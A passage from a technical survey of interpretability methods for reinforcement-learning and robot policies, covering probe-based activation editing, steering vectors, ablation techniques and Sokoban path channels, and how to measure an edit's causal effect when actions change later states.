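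The agent-direction probe had a weak effect here, whereas Bush and colleagues redirected their agent in over 90% of levels. The two teams studied different networks and counted success differently, but the difference in levels probably explains most of the gap. To push a box to the right, the agent must stand on its left, so a plan for the boxes largely determines where the agent walks. Changing the agent's route therefore usually disrupts that plan on a hard level, but not in an Agent-Shortcut level, where both paths lead to the same boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues also tested simple levels. Where two paths were equally good, a single edit with the agent-direction probe at the first step determined which one the agent took. In a nearly empty level, the box-direction probe was more effective. They similarly conclude that the agent gives priority to box directions and uses its own directions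 as secondary guidance.

### Why the agent replans when the edit stops

An imposed plan rarely outlasts the edit if the agent can find a better one. In the nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the network's activations for four steps to impose a roundabout route for the box, and the agent followed it during those steps. When they stopped editing on the fifth step, the agent found a shorter route and took it.

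The researchers suggest this happens because they edited only the square where the box, the agent or the target was at the time. The other squares still held parts of the old plan, which contradicted the new label. The network also has many chances to resolve the contradiction, because at every step it receives the board again and computes further, and its plans normally improve as it does so. Bush and colleagues saw the same flexibility without editing activations. When they added a wall across a planned route in the middle of a level, the decoded plan changed within a few steps to go around it.

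Replanning is thus expected from a network that keeps revising its plan, whether or not the revision amounts to search. It also affects how to measure an edit's success. If a researcher edits the activations once and sees no effect on the agent's behaviour ten moves later, that is weak evidence that the edit failed to change the plan at the time. The researcher should either keep applying the edit for as long as the concept is supposed to matter under the hypothesis, or measure the very next action.

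### A partner's intention that did not steer the agent

*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (Cao, 2026) applies the method of Bush and colleagues to two cooperating agents. Both start at the bottom of a 9×7 grid, and each must reach its own goal at the end of one of three corridors. Each agent sees its partner's moves but not its partner's goal, and they incur a penalty if they collide at a corridor's entrance. The network is a modified DRC(3,3) whose recurrent state keeps the layout of the grid.

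Cao trained probes on one agent's recurrent state to predict which corridor the other agent would choose. The F1 score was 0.344 at the start of an episode, about chance for three options, and 0.903 by the fifth step. Cao then took the probe's vector for one corridor, scaled it to the magnitude of the recurrent state and added it to that state during an episode. The action probabilities shifted slightly at that step, but the agent's subsequent behavior changed little.

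Cao measured the shift with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Only the vector for the right-hand corridor produced a larger divergence than a random vector did, and it was only 1.35 times as large. Because the KL divergence doesn't measure the direction of a shift, even this result does not show that the agent moved as though its partner were going right.

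Cao's explanation is that the probe finds the direction that best predicts the corridor, but the policy processes the recurrent state through non-linear gates and then through a layer that compresses 2,016 numbers into 256. The policy may therefore use many weak signals of the partner's intention, none of them well aligned with the probe's direction. Cao expects this problem to be worse for a distant goal than for the single pushes and steps in Sokoban, which are closer to the action.

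If Cao is right, a better probe might succeed. Emneby and colleagues would choose the penalty on the probe's weights by how well the resulting edits work. Tucker and colleagues suggest dropout, which hides a random subset of the activations at each step of the probe's training so that the probe can't rely on just one of several redundant copies of the same information. The evidence for dropout is modest. Edits through ordinary linear probes raised an image classifier's accuracy from about 51% to 53%, and edits through probes trained with dropout raised it to 54%, but dropout made no significant difference in the experiment with cars.

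Several other explanations fit Cao's result equally well. For example, the agent may have had little use for its partner's intention. It already had access to its own goal, and its partner's corridor mattered only when the two were about to block each other. At other times, even a perfectly accurate edit would have left its moves unchanged.

The probe may also have detected the partner's position instead of its intention. After five steps, a partner heading for the left corridor will often be on the left of the grid, where the other agent can see it. A probe on the raw observation would have shown how much of the 0.903 comes from position. The partner's visibility would also explain why the effect faded. Cao measured the effect of a single injection, and at the next step the agent again saw its partner heading somewhere else.

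Cao raises the further problem that one network controlled both agents. The network had therefore learned to pursue every goal itself, and an apparent model of the partner might be a by-product of the shared weights. The test also used only one intervention strength, and the Sokoban results show that the effect of an edit can depend heavily on that choice.

Patching could separate some of these possibilities. The researcher would find two episodes in which the agents' positions and the first agent's goal are the same, but the second agent is heading for a different corridor. At a moment when a collision is possible, the researcher would copy the first agent's whole recurrent state from one episode into the other. If the first agent's action then changed appropriately, the state would contain information about the partner that the policy uses, and the problem would be the probe's vector. If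 the action did not change, a better probe direction would not help in that situation.

Cao also tested agents that other researchers had trained on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. The agents' network compresses the 5×5 board into 64 numbers before the recurrent layer, so no part of the state corresponds to a particular square. When Cao wrote the probe's vector for a dish into this state, the team's score fell by 20 points. In Sokoban, a researcher can add "push right" at one square and predict which box will move. The Overcooked edit didn't specify where the dish was or who was holding it, so a researcher could not predict a particular action from it. The score might have fallen because the edit gave the agent a false belief about a dish, or because it damaged the state. A researcher could make more precise edits by training separate probes for "dish on this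 counter" and "partner holds a dish", but each would need its own labelled data, whereas in Sokoban a single probe serves every square.

### Steering gridworld, chess and football policies

In 2026, several groups edited policies mainly to control them. This steering succeeds if the behaviour changes in the desired way, whatever the edited direction represents. Researchers can therefore choose the direction by its effect on the actions, which makes success weaker evidence of how the policy works without the edit.

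A steering vector is commonly computed as the average activation over examples of the desired behaviour minus the average over examples of the opposite behaviour. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, describe a case where this fails. They trained a feedforward policy to cross a small grid by either an upper or a lower route, then tried to make it prefer the upper one. At the fork, the network receives the same observation whichever route it is about to take, so its activations are the same and their difference is zero. Averaging over whole routes gives a nonzero vector, but that vector describes the squares the agent reaches after choosing. With this vector, the probability of the upper route was 0.41, compared with 0.43 without the edit.

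Their own method starts from the actions. For episodes sampled from the policy itself, the steering vector is the average over all decisions of

(G − b)·∇ₕ log π(a | o),

where G is the return under a temporary reward for the new behaviour, b is a baseline such as the average return, and the gradient ∇ₕ log π(a | o) is the direction in which the activations h would have to move to make the chosen action a more likely. The vector therefore favours actions that led to better results than usual. With it, the probability of the upper route rose to 0.82.

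Adding this vector can make "up" more likely even if the network contains no concept of an upper route. Suppose the agent can only go up or down at the fork, and P(up) = σ(u·h), where h is the activations and u is the weights of the last layer. The gradient of log P(up) is (1 − P)u, and that of log P(down) is −Pu. With one example of each route, and G − b equal to +1 for up and −1 for down, the weighted sum is (1 − P)u + Pu = u. The vector is therefore the same direction the last layer uses to compute P(up), so adding it to h necessarily raises P(up).

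Poupart and colleagues also replace the search for a good strength with a budget ε for the KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities. For small edits, the right multiplier for a steering vector v is

α = √(2ε / vᵀFv),

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the action probabilities are to movement in each direction. In the example, F = P(1 − P)uuᵀ. If P = 0.5 and u has length 1, a budget of 0.1 gives an edit about 0.89 units long, which raises P(up) from 0.50 to 0.71. The budget limits how much the policy changes in total, but it does not guarantee that the change has anything to do with the intended concept.

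Their chess results illustrate the difference. They steered Maia, a network that learned to predict human players' moves, with separate vectors for forks, pins and skewers, each made from 40 puzzles. On puzzles with a given motif, that motif's vector multiplied the typical probability of the correct move by about 1.5, and all three vectors together multiplied it by about 2.2. If each vector had affected only its own motif, adding the other two would not have raised the probability further. The vectors probably promote something that tactical puzzles have in common, such as a preference for forcing moves.

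Over five matches of simulated football, a vector fitted to reward passing raised one team's completed passes from 6 to about 30 per match, while a random vector left them at about 6. Poupart and colleagues say that such an effect alone does not establish what the vector means.

### Steering robots towards "failure"

In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, on tasks with unfamiliar backgrounds or object positions. For each task, they recorded up to ten successful and ten failed attempts and trained linear classifiers to tell from the activations whether an attempt was failing. They then added the classifiers' weight vectors to the activations, without changing the policy's own weights. Average success on 15 simulated tasks rose from 44.4% to 66.2%, while adding a random direction instead gave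 44.0%.

The comparison with a random direction shows that the classifiers had found something relevant to the robot's behaviour. But the edits that helped did not always push the activations away from the "failure" side, as they should have if they worked by removing an internal sign of failure. Lei and colleagues tried pushing in one direction and switched to the opposite one if performance declined as the edit grew stronger. Of the 12 simulated tasks that improved, five did so with a push towards "failure", as did both tasks on a real robot. In one task that improved this way, putting a milk carton in a basket, success rose from 19.3% to 72.7%.

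Lei and colleagues suggest that each direction tracks some factor that a task can have too little or too much of. If they are right, the label they trained the classifier on does not describe what the edit does. They also tried transferring a vector between two versions of a task in which the robot has to put a can of soup in a basket. The robot tended to pick up butter by mistake in the first version and salad dressing in the second. Compared with no steering, the vector raised success from 39% to 90% in the first version but lowered it from about 59% to 46% in the second.

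*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi et al., 2026) gives a reason to expect such failures of transfer. It treats probing and steering of robot policies as separate mathematical problems. Probing uses the activations to predict how a candidate series of movements would change some physical quantity, such as the height of an object. Steering changes the activations so that the policy chooses movements that raise or lower that quantity. A solution to the probing problem does not determine how the policy will respond to an edit. The same change in movement can also have different physical effects in different states, so the activation direction that raises the object generally depends on the state.

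Bush and colleagues used a stricter test than Lei and colleagues. They trained their probes only to predict what the agent would do, and the labels fixed in advance which vector to add, with which sign and at which square. If the agent had taken the long route only after they added the vector for the opposite direction, that would have been evidence against their hypothesis, whereas Lei and colleagues' rules for steering would have counted it as a success.

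## Removing a representation by ablation

Editing activations can send the Sokoban agent the long way round even if the agent does not normally rely on those activations. To test whether it does, the researcher can remove the information they carry by ablation, which replaces a component's activations with values that do not depend on the current situation. The researcher then lets the agent act as usual and measures how much worse it does.

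### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The later layers still need some input from the ablated component, so the researcher must choose a replacement activation. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of situations. Resample ablation copies it from a situation drawn at random, and the researcher averages the results over many draws.

The toy policy shows how much the choice can matter. It moves left with probability σ(4·h1 − 2), where h1 is 1 if the goal is on the left and 0 if it is on the right. Suppose the goal is on the left in 80% of situations.

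| Ablation of h1 | Value of h1 | P(left) | Probability of the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 or 0 | 0.88 or 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Zero | 0 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Mean | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Resample | 1 in 80% of draws, 0 in 20% | 0.73 on average | 0.64 |

All three ablations remove the same information, since h1 no longer depends on the goal. Zero ablation does far more damage because 0 is the value for a goal on the right, so the policy usually goes right. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of misleading information "spoofing". The mean and resample rows differ because mean ablation averages the activations, whereas resample ablation averages their effects, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out.

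According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resample ablation delete only information that varies across the reference set. For example, the cheese always lay in the top-right region of the maze mouse's training mazes. If a researcher replaces the activations of the mouse's cheese-tracking channels with their average over those mazes, the average still marks the top right, so the mouse keeps that information. Averaging over mazes with the cheese anywhere would remove it, but would leave a faint trace of cheese all over the maze, a pattern no real maze produces. A resampled pattern always comes from a real maze, but it may contradict the rest of the network's activations, for instance by placing the cheese where the current maze has a wall.

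None of the three ablation methods is always the least damaging. In image classifiers, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found zero ablation significantly less damaging than mean ablation, possibly because zero is an ordinary value for a unit that is often inactive.

Li and Janson propose replacing the component with the constant that does the least damage, found by gradient descent. No replacement that ignores the input can give a lower average loss, because the loss from a random replacement is an average of losses from constants. Any extra damage from another method must therefore be spoofing. They tested this on the language model GPT-2 small, in a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the optimal constant caused 11% of the damage of zero ablation, 33% of that of mean ablation and 18% of that of resample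 ablation. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under those three methods therefore came from the choice of replacement.

### Removing one direction

If a concept corresponds to a direction across many activations, replacing all of them would remove much else besides. The researcher can instead remove only the part of the activations h that lies along the direction. For a vector v of length 1, this projection is

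h′ = h − (h·v)v.

If h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h·v = 2.6 and h′ = (1.44, −1.08). The new activations have no component along v, since h′·v = 0, and the component perpendicular to v is unchanged. This is a zero ablation of the coordinate along v. For a mean ablation, the researcher replaces h·v in the formula with (h − μ)·v, where μ is the vector of average activations.

The projection is precise, but it often fails to remove the concept. In the toy policy, h1 and h2 both hold the goal's side. If a probe reads h1 and the researcher removes that direction, a new probe can still read the goal's side from h2. The policy fails because it uses h1. If it used h2 instead, the projection would not change its behavior. Neither outcome would show whether the policy needs information about the goal's side, because that information is still in the layer.

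Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found this problem in sequence models trained on tasks such as counting nested brackets. Removing the probe's direction reduced the models' accuracy on the bracket task by close to a third, yet a refitted probe did as well as before. Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, but less than 3% when Jiang removed the same number of random directions. One of these models had lost only 0.02% on one task when Jiang removed a single direction.

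However, removing many directions can do a lot of unintended damage. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of the amnesic-probing experiment on BERT with two methods that remove fewer directions. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average activation of all other classes to the average activation of that class. LEACE, a related method, is mathematically guaranteed to leave no linear information about the concept. The table shows the results for fine-grained parts of speech. Without any removal, BERT's word-prediction accuracy was 94.1%.

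| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

With repeated probes, removing random directions reduced accuracy even more than removing the chosen ones, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of part-of-speech information. With the other two methods, removing random directions barely reduced accuracy. For a yes-or-no concept in an agent, mean projection would remove a single direction, the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. Refitting a probe afterwards would show whether the concept could still be decoded.

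### What a loss of performance shows

If an ablation harms the agent's performance and suitable controls do not, the agent needs the removed information in the situations tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes ablation as evidence of necessity "on a distribution". For example, ablating the mouse's cheese-tracking channels might have little effect in mazes with the cheese in the top-right corner, because the mouse would go there anyway.

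An ablation that does not reduce performance is weaker evidence than one that does, since other components may hold the same information. In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) studied agents that find objects or locations in simulated rooms. Removing 10% of the units in the agents' memory did not affect performance.

Watching the agent's behaviour after an ablation can help show how it uses the information, which a loss of performance alone does not reveal. *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019) studied a simulated rodent that had to tap an orb twice, and silenced groups of units between the taps by holding them at their mean values. Silencing units in the policy layers disrupted the rodent's movements. After some units in the network's core were silenced, the rodent could still perform a spinning jump but sometimes missed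 the orb. A success rate would have counted both the disrupted movements and the misses as failures, without distinguishing problems in making a movement from problems in aiming it.

The harm from an ablation may also have little to do with the component's content. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) compared each mean ablation in several image classifiers with a version of the same change whose values they had shuffled among the channels, which kept its size the same. In the smallest MambaVision network, ablating a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled change lowered it by about as much. In DeiT-Small, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change, so the content mattered there.

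### Path channels in the Sokoban agent

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) combined ablation with edits and weight analysis to explain how their Sokoban agent stores and makes its plans. Many of the 96 channels in the network's recurrent state are "path channels". In these channels, a high activation at a square means that a box on that square, or the agent, will later move off it in a particular direction, so researchers can read them without a probe. For example, if a box has to go down two squares and then right two squares, a "down" channel is active at the first two squares of its route and a "right" channel at the next two.

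The researchers labelled the channels by watching their activations as the agent played.

| Group | What the activations mark | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which the agent will push a box in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Squares from which the agent will step in one direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Future moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action | The agent's very next move | 8 |
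| Entities | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | No pattern the researchers could name | 21 |

The 59 channels in the first three rows are the path channels. To check the labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from the positions of objects on the board and from future moves. The predictions correlated with the real activations at 66% for box-movement channels, 48% for combined-path channels and 40% for unlabelled ones. Predictions from object positions alone correlated at less than 20% for every channel. Some of the unlabelled channels therefore probably contain some information about the plan too, and the groups are less distinct than the channel counts make them appear.

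### Clearing the stored plan

When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the entire hidden state with its mean at the start of every step, the agent solved no levels, which shows only that the hidden state matters. To test whether the path channels in particular store the plan, they used a single-step cache ablation. They set the selected channels' stored values to zero and let the network recompute those channels from the board and the unablated channels. The recomputed channels could still hold anything the network can compute within one step, but not a plan built up over several steps. This also kept their activations closer to normal than holding them at zero would have.

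| Channels cleared | Fall in solve rate on medium-difficulty levels |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

The 57.6% and 10.5% figures aren't directly comparable, because clearing 59 channels disturbs the network more than clearing 37, whatever the channels contain. When the random subset made the numbers of channels equal, clearing path channels still did about four times as much damage. This comparison doesn't control for the size of the disturbance, however. If path channels have larger activations, setting them to zero changes the network's state more. A shuffled control like Kousar and Zia's would show how much this matters.

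A channel can be important even if this test shows only a small loss. The 37 other channels include the eight for the next action, which carry the plan to the policy's output. Clearing their memory does little harm because the network recomputes the next action at every step.

### Edits that check the labels

Ablation shows that the agent needs the path channels, but it would give the same result if the researchers had mixed up the "left" and "right" labels. To test the labels, they edited the channels according to them and tried to make the agent take a different action from the one it had chosen. The table shows how often this worked in 10,000 moves, along with the earlier best-case results for edits made through probes.

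| Edited channels | Success | Success of probe edits |
|---|---|---|
| Next action, copied to every square | 99.7% | – |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% | – |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1% | – |
| Box movement | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% | 20.7% |

The box-movement channels did only slightly better than the probe, and the margins of error, about two points either way, nearly account for the difference. The agent-movement channels did much better. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, so part of each edit changed the wrong channels. The agent-movement edits still failed almost half the time. These channels affect the next move only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the researchers did not exclude moves in which it was pushing one.

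The high success rates for the next-action channels say little about planning, because these channels are so close to the output.

### How the network extends and prunes a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues then examined the weights connecting the channels to find out how the network plans. Weights that process the image of the board activate path channels next to boxes and targets. Plan-extension kernels, which are 3×3 blocks of weights, then lengthen each piece of route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the pieces meet. Some kernels continue a route in the same direction, and others make it turn by passing the activation to a channel for another direction. The turning kernels have smaller weights, so the network tends to turn only when it cannot go straight.

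Obstacles produce negative activations, and the same kernels spread these back along the route. This prunes the dead end and allows another route to grow. In one 20×20 level, a route growing backwards from the target ran into a wall, faded and was replaced by one that reached the box. When the researchers made the negative activations at the wall positive, the route did not fade, and the network planned a path through the wall. They repeated this intervention on cases of apparent pruning from 512 levels. It prevented pruning in 85% of cases in the channels for moves more than about ten steps ahead, but in only 49% in the channels for nearer moves, where negative activations also have other functions.

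If a box has two possible routes, the channels for different directions suppress each other at the square where the routes split, and only the stronger one stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with two equally good routes by ablating the connections between the "down" and "right" channels. With those weights set to zero, both routes stayed active. The mechanism predicts this specific failure, so the result is more informative about how the network works than a fall in the solve rate would be.

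The mechanism also explains why the agent usually takes short routes even though its path channels do not seem to represent length. A short route joins up sooner. The researchers started the network with two partly completed routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each ending two squares from the target. The network completed both and chose the longer route. When the researchers instead ended the longer route three squares from the target, the network chose the shorter one.

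On boards much larger than the training levels, the activations fade before the pieces of a route can meet. The agent failed on zigzag levels larger than 15×15, but it solved ones up to 25×25 after the researchers multiplied the weights that update its recurrent state by 1.2. Larger multipliers could make the plans chaotic.

To see whether other networks learn the same method, the researchers trained four more from different random starting weights. They labelled the channels automatically, according to how well each one predicted future moves. All four networks had path channels for both near and distant moves (21 to 28 for boxes and 6 to 8 for the agent) and similar extension kernels. Most also showed the mutual suppression between directions. On the original network, the automatic path-channel labels matched the manual ones with an F1 score of only 73.7%. The falls in solve rate and the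 success rates of the edits come from the original network alone.

The explanation also does not cover how the agent decides to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan for no apparent reason.

### Frequent concepts and important concepts

How often a concept is active is a poor guide to how much the agent needs it. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) built an agent for Go on a 7×7 board that must act through discrete concepts. Pravetz first trained an ordinary agent, then sorted its activations during play into 64 clusters, which serve as the concepts. A new policy receives only the index of the cluster that the current position falls into. Nobody has given the clusters meanings in terms of Go.

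Pravetz ablated a concept by replacing the agent's move with a random legal one whenever that concept was active. Without ablation, the agent won every game against the program GnuGo. The most frequent concept was active in 33.0% of positions, and ablating it lowered the win rate by 9.4 percentage points. Another concept was active in only 15.4% of positions, but ablating it lowered the win rate by 48.2 points. Ablating a third, active in 6.3% of positions, lowered it as much as ablating the most frequent one.

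This kind of ablation changes the agent's move, not its activations. It mixes two effects, because the agent loses whatever the concept contributed and also plays random moves, some of them bad. The win rate is also a coarse measure. A policy that made the same choice in every position won about 97% of its games against GnuGo, so many of the agent's usual moves may be unnecessary for winning. The ablation identifies one concept whose moves matter a great deal against this opponent, but it doesn't show what that concept represents.

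Pravetz also changed the concept without changing the position, and the agent's move changed in 69.4% of cases. The concept is the policy's only input, so it was bound to control the move, and the figure mainly measures how often two concepts lead to different moves.

### Choosing what to ablate from the weights

Taufeeque and colleagues had to inspect 96 channels by hand to decide what to ablate. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, instead trained agents whose weights indicate the candidates. Where an ordinary layer applies a non-linear function, a bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. Its outputs can then be rewritten exactly as a sum of squares,

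output = λ₁(f₁·x)² + λ₂(f₂·x)² + …,

where x is the input to the layer. The vectors fᵢ, called eigenfilters, have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the numbers λᵢ measure their strength. For example, the product 2x₁x₂ equals ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½(x₁ − x₂)². Its eigenfilters are (1, 1)/√2 with λ = 1 and (1, −1)/√2 with λ = −1. To ablate an eigenfilter, the researcher deletes its term from the sum.

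The method also works for combinations of outputs, including a probe's direction. Oozeer and colleagues trained a probe to detect cheese at one position in the maze. They split the probe's weights into a few main channel directions and calculated the preceding layer's eigenfilters for the strongest of these. The top positive and negative eigenfilters together acted as a cheese detector. The bilinear agents learned four video games, including the maze, about as well as ordinary ones.

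In the layer that computes the maze agent's actions, many eigenfilters had substantial strengths, but keeping only the strongest one for each action preserved a success rate of nearly 100%. In the convolutional layers, keeping two eigenfilters per channel necessarily restored full performance. Each channel's output is a single product of two weighted sums, which has at most two eigenfilters, so nothing was removed. Keeping only one per channel was a more informative test, and the agent still solved the mazes, although it made some wrong moves.

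These ablations removed eigenfilters for channels and actions but not the ones that detect cheese, so they do not show whether the mouse needs its cheese detector to find the cheese. The decomposition also requires a network with bilinear layers, so researchers would have to retrain the existing maze, Sokoban and chess networks with such layers before using it.

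## Measuring an effect when actions change what happens next

Editing an agent's network can change its action, which changes the next observation and therefore the actions that follow. After a few steps, the edited and unedited agents may be in different parts of the level. Any difference in their behaviour then combines the edit's effect on the network with the effect of being somewhere else. Ablating part of an image classifier avoids this problem because the experiment ends after one output.

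Suppose a level has two rooms. An agent goes left on 20% of its steps in room A and 80% in room B, and it spends 90% of its time in room A. Overall, it goes left on 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26% of its steps. An edit makes it leave room A earlier, so it now spends half its time in each room, but its rate of left moves within each room stays the same. The agent now goes left on 50% of its steps overall. A researcher who only counted left moves would wrongly conclude that the edit makes the agent prefer left.

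### Direct effects and effects through the environment

Let d(s) be the share of time the unedited agent spends in state s, and d′(s) the share for the edited agent. With π and π′ as their policies, the difference in how often they take action a is

Σ d′(s)π′(a|s) − Σ d(s)π(a|s) = Σ d(s)[π′(a|s) − π(a|s)] + Σ [d′(s) − d(s)]π′(a|s),

where each sum runs over all states. The sum containing π′ − π is the direct effect, because it compares the two policies in the same states. The last sum is the effect of visiting different states. In the example, the direct effect inside the rooms is zero, and the change of rooms accounts for all 24 percentage points.

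A researcher can measure an edit's direct effect by recording the unedited agent's episodes and replaying the observations through the network with and without the edit. The edited network's actions are never carried out, so they can't change later states.

Without replay, two runs can quickly become too different to compare. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a language-model agent that often tried to use buttons and search boxes that did not exist on the web page. They tried to create counterfactual pairs by taking the valid action the agent had chosen off its list of options. This made the agent invent an element in only 38% of cases, and the two runs had diverged too far to compare after a single step.

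The effect of one changed action on the final outcome can be divided in a similar way. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) defines the direct effect by keeping all later actions the same as in the original run, and the total effect by letting the agent choose them again. The difference between the two is the effect through later decisions. But the fixed actions may make little sense after the change. For example, a mouse that goes right instead of up and then repeats the moves from its old route will probably walk into walls. In Mahale's worked example, when the intervention changed the action, the agent would have chosen the fixed continuation only about one time in ten.

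The effects through later actions and through the environment don't always add up to the total effect. Suppose a changed action gives the agent a key, and the agent later walks to a locked door because it has the key. If only the later actions change, the agent reaches the door without a key. If only the state changes, it has the key but never goes to the door. Each change alone has no effect on the reward, but both together increase it by 1. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) solves this by adding the effect through later actions alone to the further effect of the changed states once those actions have changed. In the key example, this gives 0 + 1 = 1.

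They applied the method to a simulation of sepsis treatment in which an AI recommends treatments and a clinician can override them. In one failed treatment, a different decision by the clinician at step 10 would have given an 82% chance of success. The method attributed 45.6% of this effect to the later decisions of the AI and the clinician, and 54.4% to the patient's condition. The split depends partly on the order of the calculation. In the key example, starting with the states would attribute the whole effect to the actions.

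### Choosing what to measure

| Measure | Claim it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Change in action probabilities in fixed states | The edited activations affect the choice of action in those states | The change may be too small to matter |
| Share of fixed states in which the likeliest action changes | The effect is large enough to reverse a choice | It misses any shift that stops short of a reversal |
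| Route taken | The edit controls behaviour over many steps | If there are few routes, a random disturbance may produce the intended one |
| Level solved | The agent needs the ablated information to complete the task | Many kinds of damage cause the same failure |
| Total reward | The edit makes the agent better or worse at its training task | Very different behaviour can earn the same reward |

For measures based on actions or routes, researchers should count changes to the predicted action separately from other changes. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) makes this distinction and treats an intervention without an intended target as a test of disruption, not of control. Total reward is the least informative measure for understanding mechanism. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, which studied agents foraging among predators, argues that comparing reward curves is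 not enough to understand even an agent's behaviour.

Episode-level measures can greatly magnify small effects. Suppose a route needs ten correct moves, and the agent makes each one with probability 0.9. It completes the route with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If an ablation lowers each probability to 0.8, success falls to 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. A ten-point drop per move has removed about two thirds of the agent's successes. On a route of 50 moves, success would be below 1% with or without the ablation, so the effect would be hard to detect. The calculation assumes that one mistake ends the attempt. If the agent can step back and try again, the ablation may slow it down without reducing its success rate.

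Compounding can change how an edit is assessed, as the web agent illustrates. Aghzal and colleagues found that steering corrected 85% of the invented actions but made 7% of the valid ones invalid. Before steering, 32.6% of actions were invented. These figures imply that steering raises the share of valid actions from about 67% to 90%. If steps were independent, the probability of ten valid actions in a row would rise from about 2% to 36%. But the 7% error rate would seriously harm an agent that seldom invented actions. With steering, an agent that had always acted validly would complete ten steps without an error only 48% of the time.

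Errors are often not independent. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) models a robot in which each mistake makes the next more likely by taking the robot further from the situations it trained on. A test against a fixed recording misses this deterioration. Whether a small error grows also depends on the state, so two edits with the same direct effect can have very different consequences. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026), a model given a robot's camera images and its own position readings could often predict whether a small error in an action would grow or die out, but it was much worse at predicting by how much.

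One-step and episode measures can even rank policies in opposite orders. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) tested how robot policies respond to errors in their readings. Among policies of one type, those least sensitive to these errors on fixed recordings succeeded least often when controlling the robot, even with perfect readings. The rank correlation between sensitivity on the recordings and success was 0.93 across 16 policies. A policy may look robust because its actions depend little on its readings, which makes it harder for the policy to correct its own movements.

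A one-step measure can also miss a delayed effect. *AgentDiff* (2026) reworded the tasks given to language-model agents. Rewordings that affected the meaning did not change the agents' first action, but from the second step onward the agents' written reasoning diverged more than it did after cosmetic rewordings.

### States with only one sensible action

An agent in a corridor has little reason to do anything but continue, so its probability of continuing may be close to 1. If such states make up 80% of an episode and an edit changes the relevant probability by 0.3 only at the remaining forks, the average change over all states is 0.06. Researchers should therefore report the forks separately. They should select them using the unedited policy, for example by requiring at least two actions with a probability above 10%, because selecting states where the edit worked would guarantee a large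 effect.

The same problem affects methods that redraw an action from the agent's own policy to see whether the outcome changes. If the policy always picks the same action, every redraw returns that action and the measured effect is zero, however important the decision was. Mahale recommends reporting how often the redraw changed the action, because if it never did, a zero effect doesn't show whether the decision mattered.

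### Single edits, sustained edits and memory

Making a single edit and measuring the next action gives the cleanest estimate of the direct effect. If an agent replans, as the Sokoban agents do, testing whether an edit can control a whole route requires sustaining the edit. But the effects of a sustained edit accumulate and may take the agent into states it has never encountered.

Jeong and colleagues used both kinds of test on a robot policy. In 20 fixed states, changing the edit's strength from −8 to 8 raised the gripper by a median of 9.8 mm, compared with 0.6 mm for random directions. They then applied an edit meant to change the gripper's distance from a white mug each time the robot planned its next movements. After 2.4 seconds, the gripper was 20 cm from the mug at strength −16, 11.8 cm with no edit and 9 cm at strength 16. The robot still headed for the mug in every case, so the edit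 biased its path without replacing its goal.

Jeong and colleagues recalculated the direction of the edit in each new state. The method in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also adjusts the edit's strength during the episode according to the robot's behaviour. Adjusting the strength this way is useful for control but complicates causal claims, because the result then depends on the adjustment rule as well as the edited activations.

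In an agent with a recurrent state, a single edit can influence later actions through memory as well as through the environment. The researcher can isolate the effect through memory by forcing the edited agent to take the same actions as the unedited one. Both then receive the same observations, so any remaining difference in their action probabilities comes from the recurrent state. The researcher can isolate the effect through the environment by letting the edited agent act freely and feeding its observations to an unedited copy of the network from the start of the episode. The edit can then affect the copy's memory only through those observations.

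### Random action choice and shared seeds

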